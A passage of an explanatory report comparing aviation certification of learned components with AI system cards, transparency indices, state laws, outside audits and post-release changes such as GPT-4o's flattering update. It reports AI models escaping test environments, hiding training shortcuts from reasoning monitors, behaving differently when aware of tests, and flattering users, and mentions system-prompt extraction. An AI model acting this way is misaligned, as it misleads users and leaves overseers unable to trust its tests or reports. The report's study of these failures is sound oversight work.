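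Changing the hardware can also change the model. The new chip might use less precise numbers to save time and memory. If the system reports a runway whenever its confidence reaches 0.500, rounding could reduce its confidence for a hazy photograph from 0.503 to 0.498, and it would no longer report the runway. EASA allows simpler arithmetic if the behaviour stays within the tolerances. Otherwise, the manufacturer must verify the altered model as part of the learning process, so reusing the training evidence would save less work.

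The manufacturer would then compare the training computers with the new chip, including their mathematical libraries. It would run the test set on the converted model and check how the model handles sensor noise, unusual cases and bad weather. It would then test the component on the actual hardware, first on its own and then with the camera and the rest of the system connected. It would also have to show that the confidence estimates, monitoring and recording still work.

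Graphics processors, which run most large AI models, would be harder to approve. EASA acknowledges that its existing hardware guidance does not cover some of their features, such as operations whose timing or order can vary, and that these processors will need their own guidance.

The same approach would suit a company that serves one language model on several kinds of chip. The hash of the weights might be identical everywhere, but the company would need separate test results for each platform. It would also have to record which platform handled each request, so that an auditor investigating a bad answer would know which results to check.

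### Models from other developers

Aircraft manufacturers may prefer to use a model that someone else has trained. EASA requires them to first assess whether its intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance suit the new purpose. They must also consider whether its documentation is adequate and whether the licence permits the use.

A manufacturer that uses an off-the-shelf model prepares its own test data and may use the supplier's documents as evidence for much of the training. If those documents are insufficient, the manufacturer must meet the training objectives itself. This would be very difficult with many open-weight language models, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data.

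The manufacturer must also identify any model functions it will not use and prepare to deactivate them. That might be feasible for an image system with separate outputs for aircraft, birds and drones. A language model's ability to summarise maintenance reports is not separate from its ability to write poems or invent part numbers, so the manufacturer could not keep the first and switch off the others. It could filter the outputs, but would then need evidence that the filter worked.

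If the manufacturer trains the model further for its own task, nearly all the objectives for data, training and implementation apply. EASA also wants the manufacturer to keep track of the original model's version and documents. This is much stricter than current practice with open-weight models.

### Three uses for recorded data

Objective EXP-09 requires a way to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour afterwards. EASA identifies three uses for it:

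- The airline or other operator monitors whether it is using the system safely. Many airlines already analyse flight data for this purpose.
- The company that designed the system looks for unexpected behaviour and for changes in operating conditions. For instance, the cameras might be seeing more snow than the training data contained.
- Accident investigators reconstruct what the system received, what it produced and how it interacted with the crew.

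One recorder may serve several of these uses. It should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and run for as long as the system operates. If it is carried on an aircraft for accident investigation, its memory must survive a crash and keep its contents for long periods without power. The manufacturer must also supply the tools and documentation needed to convert the recording into a form that a person can analyse.

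EASA wants investigators to be able to tell when communication between the AI and its user had deteriorated, which could require voice recordings or images of what the user was doing, in addition to the system's inputs and outputs. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Such recordings would let investigators check assumptions like these against what a crew actually did.

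Providers of AI models usually keep some logs, but a company that builds a product on a hosted model may see only its own requests and the answers, and not necessarily know which version or filters produced them. EXP-09 is a useful precedent because it treats the operator, the designer and the investigator as separate users of the data and requires the applicant to provide for each. But chatbot conversations contain far more personal information than images of runways, so a comparable rule for chatbots would need strict limits on who could read the conversations and for how long.

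### What EASA will not yet accept

Even with these objectives, EASA will initially reject models trained on labelled data in components at assurance levels A and B, the two highest. In aircraft, it will accept unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. EASA explains that it has little operational experience with the guidance and does not yet have ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels.

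An applicant also cannot lower the level assigned to part of a learned component by arguing that something else would catch its mistakes. A learned version of MCAS would therefore probably have been unacceptable, because Boeing had classed one of MCAS's failures as hazardous.

Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some learned systems, including one that reads runway signs, can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C. They conclude that higher levels need dedicated methods. The limit thus broadly matches what researchers have demonstrated, and EASA plans to revisit it as experience grows.

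### How far the rules have got

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the proposal's detailed specifications respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A later proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. The project's terms of reference list the affected rules, which include those for aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, aerodromes and ground handling.

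| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Levels 1 and 2; supervised learning and some objectives for unsupervised learning | Published guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
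| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and certification of aircraft systems that use machine learning, starting with supervised learning | In preparation |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07 by September 2026. The details of Issue 02, including its excluded assurance levels, could still change before any become binding.

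EASA (2026) announced that the proposed Issue 03 would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge. A developer can train a model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, freeze it and then submit it for approval, so the learning need not happen in service.

Learning in service is a more serious problem for this system. CM-01 refers to the data sets for a frozen model, and the conversion process in Issue 02 turns the weights into constants. A model that adjusted its weights after every flight would soon differ from the one the applicant had tested, and each aircraft could have a different version. The applicant would need to show in advance that every permitted adjustment was safe, or test each new version before using it.

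Language models also remain largely outside the framework. EASA includes them in its long-term plans, but NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention language models. They were still a subject for research sessions at EASA's AI conference in September.

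ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment. It is meant to give manufacturers a recognised process for certifying learned components, much as DO-178C does for conventional software. It initially focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service. Zietsman gave a target publication date of December 2026, and in August Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

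The FAA has also issued initial guidance in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing aviation processes. It sets out principles and plans but no detailed objectives like EASA's, so an American applicant has less guidance to work from.

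### Applying aviation's requirements to the prompt

Zietsman accepts that tracing fails for an AI system, but argues that it can still work for the documents that govern the system, such as a system prompt or a company's policy for an AI agent. These documents are written in ordinary language and do not change while the model runs, so a reviewer can check them before release, as aviation engineers check software requirements.

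He would require each document to link its instructions to ways of checking them, and to state what evidence would be sufficient and when the document needs a new review. The last idea comes from DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools. If a company changes the environment in which it uses an approved tool, it must show that the approval still applies or qualify the tool again.

For example, a bank's system prompt might tell a model never to give investment advice. Zietsman's approach would also require a definition of investment advice, a set of test questions and a maximum number of wrong answers. The document could then require a new review whenever the provider changed the model or the bank added a product. This would take little work and would catch the common mistake of testing a prompt with one model and then keeping it for the next without retesting.

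Zietsman's evidence that such rules are necessary is weaker. Five language models scored 34 governance documents against PromptQ, a framework of seven principles that he designed himself. Thirty-two of the documents scored below 3.5 out of seven, and none had an expiry or review date. Zietsman acknowledges that it is circular to use his own framework to find a gap that the framework is meant to fill. He answers that the principles draw on established fields and that all five models gave the same result on the missing review dates.

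The finding about review dates is fairly convincing for these documents, since anyone could check it by reading them. The low overall scores mainly show that the documents did not follow PromptQ. Zietsman has no data on whether low-scoring documents lead to more failures, and says such data would be needed to set a sensible pass mark.

He also concedes that a complete document cannot make a model follow it. In aviation, good requirements are useful largely because engineers then test the product against them, and a well-written prompt would need the same testing. He goes too far, however, in ruling out a transfer of aviation practice to AI systems themselves. EASA's guidance applies version control, change assessment and operational recording to learned components, though it drops the tracing of requirements to individual weights.

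### Setting a maximum failure rate

EASA's objectives leave each project to decide much of what counts as acceptable performance. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that authorities set the acceptable level publicly and in advance. An authority would choose a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A tester would then estimate the system's failure rate and certify the system only if the upper limit of the estimate was within that maximum. After a significant update, the tester would repeat the procedure with the same threshold.

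The method works without access to the model's weights. The tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example by adding glare or sensor noise. For each copy, the tester records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. The tester then repeats this for many photographs and averages the results to get a failure rate for the whole category.

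Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, which they take from aviation. They propose calculating the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. For scores between 0 and 1, a one-sided bound requires ln(1/α) ÷ 2t² independent samples, where t is the margin of error and α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 photographs, and a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion. At a million photographs per second, the second test would take about 73,000 years.

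The method therefore suits failure rates of a few per cent much better than the rates aviation demands for its most critical systems. Aviation doesn't test software this way. It sets failure probabilities for systems, but DO-178C specifies how carefully developers must work and assigns no failure rate to the finished program.

Starting only with correctly classified photographs also leaves out the system's ordinary mistakes. A braking system could miss one pedestrian in twenty and still get an excellent score if it reliably recognised the other nineteen through glare and noise. The authority would need a separate limit for ordinary mistakes. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, which are a major concern for chatbots.

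The method assumes that a model's confidence values follow a bell curve, but those of language models often did not when researchers introduced random typing errors. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values in an exhaustive check, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest changing the range of inputs until the assumption holds, for instance by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. The resulting certificate would not cover the typing errors that users would still make.

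Even so, a public threshold could form part of the certification basis that general-purpose AI lacks. An authority could apply it with simpler tests than those Levy and Perl propose. For example, the authority might require that a customer-service model reveal private data in no more than one of every 1,000 attempts using a specified set of attacks.

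## The system card of a frontier model

EASA's guidance lists the evidence an applicant should keep about a learned component before approval. Companies that build general-purpose AI models have no such list, so they developed their own document, the system card. It began as a page or two on a model's accuracy and now often runs past a hundred pages.

### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short summary with each trained model. The summary would have nine sections, including ones on the model's version, intended use, training data and test results. Their main concern was models that work well on average but fail for some groups of people. Their example card for a smile detector therefore gave separate error rates for men and women, and for younger and older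 people.

A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, one of Mitchell's co-authors, drew on aerospace and other safety-critical industries in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which describes how a company could audit its own system before release. The paper borrows failure modes and effects analysis, long used in aerospace, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and rate the likelihood and severity of each failure. It also borrows the design history file, a collection of documents from a product's development, from the medical device industry. Many developers have since adopted the public card, but outsiders rarely see any internal file they keep like the one Raji and colleagues proposed.

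When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a 60-page system card on the model's dangers and safeguards. It declined to disclose the model's size, architecture, data or training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives little space to data and training. Its contents list shows that section starting on page 6 and the next on page 7, while the section on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning takes up about 28 pages.

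Smaller projects often document less. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied the documentation of 240 popular open-source AI projects. They describe model cards as static checklists that are hard to maintain across versions, and say that fields such as update history are often missing.

### The card for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic, another large American developer, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a single system card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer.

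Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review, goes through the card section by section and quotes from it. The card also includes a summary by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, which METR (2026) published separately. The table compares the card with an aircraft's type design, data sheet and related documents:

| Item | In an aircraft's documents | In the card | Evidence |
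|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | A document number for each model's type design | Partial | Product name and date; METR tested an earlier snapshot |
| Intended use | Category and permitted kinds of operation | Partial | General use for Fable, approved organisations for Mythos |
| Limits | Maximum weights, speeds and temperatures | Partial | Weaknesses in particular tasks, but "general use" has no clear boundary |
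| Data | Materials, in the type design | Partial | A short summary, much like those in earlier cards |
| Training process | Manufacturing processes, in the type design | Partial | The same summary, plus findings on cheating during training |
| Test methods and results | Compliance reports, mostly confidential | Present | Long sections on biology, cybersecurity, honesty and other subjects |
| Known defects | Airworthiness directives; open defects in each aircraft's file | Present | Sections on escapes from test environments and self-serving bias |
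| Safeguards | Protective features and safety assessments | Present | Sections on harmful requests and on attacks through web pages and files |
| Operating instructions | Approved flight manual | Absent | Anthropic publishes a separate guide |
| Revision history | Issue number and list of changes | Partial | Describes alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment |

The card gives the public far more about tests and defects than an aircraft's data sheet does. Nobody could have learned from the 737's data sheet that MCAS relied on one sensor. In the card, Anthropic reports that its new model shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biological research, such as citing papers of little relevance and overestimating how novel an idea is.

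The card is weakest on the details a manufacturer would put in the type design. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between its training section and those in earlier cards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's 2025 cards named broad kinds of data, such as public web pages and material from contractors, which is less specific than a type design's description of materials.

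### Tests without a pass mark

For one of its biology tests, Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours for a difficult research task with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without it, and in another, 14 of 16 thought so. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

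Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second, more serious threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have crossed it. The figure rose from 8.4 days to 15, but a reader cannot tell whether 20 or 50 days would have required stronger safeguards.

Anthropic can also change its thresholds. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), the public version of an internal document from August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. An aircraft manufacturer has to agree any change to the certification basis with the authority. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that the new model does not cross the threshold for automating research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much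 as 3. Informed readers can disagree about this indefinitely because no outside body has set the rule.

### Which model the tests covered

METR based its summary on observations from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. In a later report, it calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that a later version followed. If Anthropic trained the model further after that snapshot, METR's findings may not describe exactly what customers received. The difference may be small, but to judge that, a reader would need a list of changes like the one EASA requires for test specimens.

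The argument that the model is safe also has parts with different dates. The August risk report resembles an aircraft's safety assessment more than the system card does. It uses a series of numbered claims to argue that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two of its claims are that models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably notice severe misalignment. The main argument covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". The November card updates the conclusion for Mythos 5.2 by describing what changed.

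Updating an earlier argument saves work and is reasonable if the update considers every claim in the original. Boeing took a similar approach with the MAX, and lost track of MCAS among documents that revised earlier documents. An auditor should therefore check that Anthropic either retested each August claim for the new model or explained why it did not.

Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects them. Volkswagen deliberately fitted its diesel cars with software that cut emissions when it recognised an official test. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the card's figures on this. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge then scored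 each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested seemed to have shaped something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this, but objects that it gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right. If the model behaved slightly better in those conversations, the safety results would need a small correction. If it behaved much better, they could be badly misleading.

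### Instructions and revisions outside the card

Customers learn how to operate the model from Anthropic's online guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. It covers how to set the effort level, what to do when the model stops before finishing, and how to adapt instructions written for earlier models. Anthropic can change the guide without issuing a new card, much as Boeing could change procedures in the MAX's operating manual without asking the FAA. Since a customer's instructions affect the model's behaviour, the card should at least identify which edition of the guide was current during testing.

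Fast mode is another setting to record. Anthropic sells it as an option that produces text up to 2.5 times faster. An auditor would want to know which mode Anthropic tested, because the faster one might use different numerical code even if the weights are identical.

The best example of a revision history is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which is dated 9 June and has a changelog for 11 June. Some entries are trivial, such as standardising the spelling. Others correct errors that matter to anyone repeating a test. Anthropic had named the wrong effort setting for the best result on one benchmark and had put the wrong model's name on several charts.

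The changelog also records a change to the product. Anthropic had originally described in the card a safeguard that could act, without the user knowing, against attempts to use the model to develop rival frontier models. The programmer Simon Willison reported a "huge outcry" over this policy, and Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. In the revised card, Anthropic describes a safeguard that passes such requests to one of its Opus models. Publishing the policy allowed outsiders to object to it, and Anthropic changed it within days.

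However, Anthropic also removed a footnote about how the model behaved under the old safeguard, because it was no longer relevant to the current product. Someone investigating an odd answer from 10 June would still find that footnote relevant. A developer could keep every edition of a card online with the dates when it applied, so that the original stays visible, as British rules require for maintenance records.

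OpenAI spreads its revisions over more documents. It published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate card for an update to two other models, followed on 7 October. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added the GPT-6.1 Terra variant on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November with its own change log. Giving an update its own card is good practice. But the FAA covers every 737 since 1967 in one data sheet, and a similar index of models, versions and cards would show auditors which documents apply.

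### Recording a mistake in training

A developer could also use a card to record mistakes in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. A developer might penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem, and accidentally apply the penalty to this reasoning. The model could then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. Staff who read the reasoning would see fewer mentions of shortcuts and might conclude that the model had improved.

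In a factory, this would be a production deviation: the process did not follow the approved instructions. A developer that measured the effect and published it would warn others about a mistake they could easily make. An aircraft manufacturer would also have to control the faulty product, which requires a more specific record:

- The training run, the dates, and every saved copy of the weights made after the mistake began.
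- How staff discovered the mistake, and why earlier checks missed it.
- What the company did with the affected weights. It might discard them, retrain from an earlier copy, or decide to use them anyway, in which case a named person would have to justify the decision.
- Whether any affected weights, or data generated by them, went into another model.
- What the company changed to prevent a repeat, and the results of the tests it ran afterwards.

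The item about other models would probably be the hardest to complete. A mechanic can tag a faulty bracket and lock it away, but developers often train one model on another's output, so the habit of hiding shortcuts could pass to a later model even if its own training contained no mistake.

### How complete the disclosures are

Researchers have tried to measure how much developers disclose, with very different results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by a team based largely at Stanford, scores companies on 100 indicators covering how they built their main model, what it can do, and how people use it after release. The researchers asked companies for information and gathered it themselves for those that did not take part.

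IBM scored 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known developers did much worse, with Anthropic scoring 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14. The average fell to about 41 from 58 the year before, but the researchers also changed the indicators and added companies, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much disclosure declined. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

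*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used automated searches of public documents to evaluate the documentation of 50 models. For each model, three language models judged whether the documents covered a subject in detail, only mentioned it or omitted it, and the majority decided. The evaluation cost less than three dollars in total. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

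xAI came joint last in the index but close to the top in the Atlas, which measures different things. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and critical risks and 15% to data, so a company can score well by writing about safety while revealing little about how it built the model. The Atlas also rewards detail without checking whether the details are true.

An auditor could not tell from either score whether a card matches the deployed model. The Atlas gives two points out of 100 for a model's version and one for its version history, so a developer could omit both and still score 97. The Atlas is more useful for finding common gaps. Tests of deception are worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available. They lost 124 of 200 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 for child safety.

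Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, including 97 for usage information. They recommend a common set of 20 to 30 fields in a format that software can read. An auditor could then compare two versions of a card automatically, which would probably help more than another hundred pages of text.

### What state laws require developers to publish

California and New York have begun to turn some of this voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release a new model or a substantially modified version, they must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk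 and the role of outside evaluators in them. Developers may publish all this information in a system card.

These larger companies must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

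New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

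Fable 5.2's card seems to go well beyond what SB 53 requires, so the law's main effect may be on companies that would otherwise publish little. The law also makes a misleading report riskier, since California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 does not require a hash, a full list of configuration items or a pass mark for any test. It also does not define "substantially modified", so developers have considerable room to decide whether an update needs a new report.

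### Trade secrets and the confidential file

Developers object that fuller disclosure would help competitors and attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and notes that malicious actors could use some of the company's safety information. xAI made the commercial argument in court in December 2025, when it challenged another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

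The argument has some force. A detailed training recipe could save a rival millions of dollars in failed experiments, and a list of phrases that get past a safety filter would mainly help people who want to evade it. Aviation has had similar concerns for decades, and deals with them by publishing a summary and keeping the full file confidential. In the 1990s, for example, the owner of a 1930s aircraft, the Fairchild F-45, asked the FAA for its technical documents so that he could restore it. The FAA refused because the manufacturer's successor claimed them as trade secrets, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008).

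But Fairchild had already given those documents to the government to get its certificate. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a document from the public, but a much weaker one to withhold it from an authority bound by confidentiality. It also doesn't apply to everything in the file. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and a company could publish its version numbers, pass marks and dates of changes without giving away how it trained the model.

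SB 53 adopts only part of aviation's arrangement. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer does not have to submit that version for approval before release, so officials may not read it unless something goes wrong.

A public authority would need enough skilled staff to use the file, as the FAA's thinly staffed oversight of Boeing illustrates. The authority would also become a target for spies. It could reduce that risk by examining the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and keeping only its own findings and the hashes of the documents it read.

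### What outside auditors can see

For now, private evaluators do some of this work by agreement with developers. METR's access to Anthropic varied a good deal over the autumn of 2026:

| Subject and date of publication | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
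| August risk report, October | The internal report only | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| AI research at Anthropic, early November | Extensive internal information | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Mythos 5.2, November | An early snapshot, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could also read the model's reasoning. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could assess whether the argument was coherent, but could not check the evidence behind it.

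On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, and METR evaluated its new models under unpaid agreements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the first results. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

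METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know where material is missing, although they have to trust METR about what it contains. Airline passengers trust the FAA similarly, but the FAA can demand documents and refuse a certificate, whereas METR needs Anthropic's cooperation and cannot stop a release.

Government bodies have some access too. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and by the private evaluator Apollo Research. The institute also tested Mythos 5.2. In an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic announced that it would regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, beyond what appears in its system cards. Such reports could add defects found in service, which a card written for release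 cannot include.

Evaluators mostly look for dangerous abilities or behaviour rather than checking a product against its file. METR (2026) states in its summary for Opus 5.5 that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. To establish that customers were using the model described in the card, an inspector would need other evidence, such as Anthropic's deployment logs and a hash computed on the servers that answer customers' requests.

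## Changes to deployed models: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

A system card describes a model at release, but developers keep changing their products afterwards, often without changing the name. In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users. A few months later, faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse. An inspector comparing hashes of the weights would have detected OpenAI's change but missed Anthropic's faults, because they were not in the weights.

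### How a flattering GPT-4o passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. After a model has learned to predict text, engineers train it on good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with several "reward signals" and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the weight given to each strongly affects the model's behaviour.

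For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. The updated model's replies validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

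OpenAI had tested the combined model before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
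| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
| Flattery | No test in the release process | None |

OpenAI decided to release an update with good scores even though a few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

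GPT-4o broke one of OpenAI's written requirements. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. An engineer following DO-178C, the aviation software standard, would have looked for the test that matched this requirement and found none. Tracing a requirement to a test doesn't require access to the model's weights.

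OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone investigating an answer from that week would have to work out whether it came from the old model before the update, the new model with its original prompt, the new model with the revised prompt, or the old model after it was restored.

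An outside hacker known as Pliny the Liberator tried to reconstruct one of these changes. He said he had used a trick to extract the updated model's system prompt, which he compared with the prompt after the rollback. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on the Sunday, so some of the differences could have come from that emergency fix, depending on when he obtained his copy.

OpenAI published two explanations. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to change its training and system prompts, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the company acknowledged that one default could not suit them all.

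OpenAI made more specific promises in its later explanation. It would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. It would also announce subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

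### What OpenAI's release notes contain now

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described an August 2024 update to GPT-4o as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that the company was still researching how to describe changes in behaviour. The note for the April 2025 update was more specific. It mentioned better use of memory, stronger problem-solving and a more proactive style, but not the new reward signal.

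Some later notes are more useful to an investigator. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In January 2026 it published a separate entry for a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt.

According to an entry from February 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings on 10 January, because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally reduced the time for the "Extended" setting as well, and restored it on 4 February. Users who chose "Extended" therefore got less thinking than before for 25 days, although the model's name had not changed.

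OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to explain known limitations. It listed several for a voice update in June 2025, but its notes on updates to the Instant models in February, March and May 2026 describe better tone and style and no weaknesses in behaviour. The notes also don't give hashes or list the tests OpenAI reran.

One model name can also refer to two versions at once. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free, Go and signed-out users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same, but ChatGPT could switch them to the updated one once they reached their message limit, so a subscriber could use both versions on the same day. To identify which version someone had used, an auditor would need to know the person's plan, the time and whether they had reached the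 limit.

OpenAI also documents some updates in system cards. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and refers readers to two earlier cards for most of the safety approach. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It also corrected some of Astra's health scores nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the test. These notes help, but a reader who wants to match a score to a product still has to work out which version OpenAI tested.

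### Three faults in Claude's serving stack

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same frozen model file and ran "exactly the same software" (Willison, 2024). He said he could not see where drift could occur.

By 2025 Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each needing its own optimisations. In August and early September, three faults overlapped. Sam McAllister of Anthropic describes them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025):

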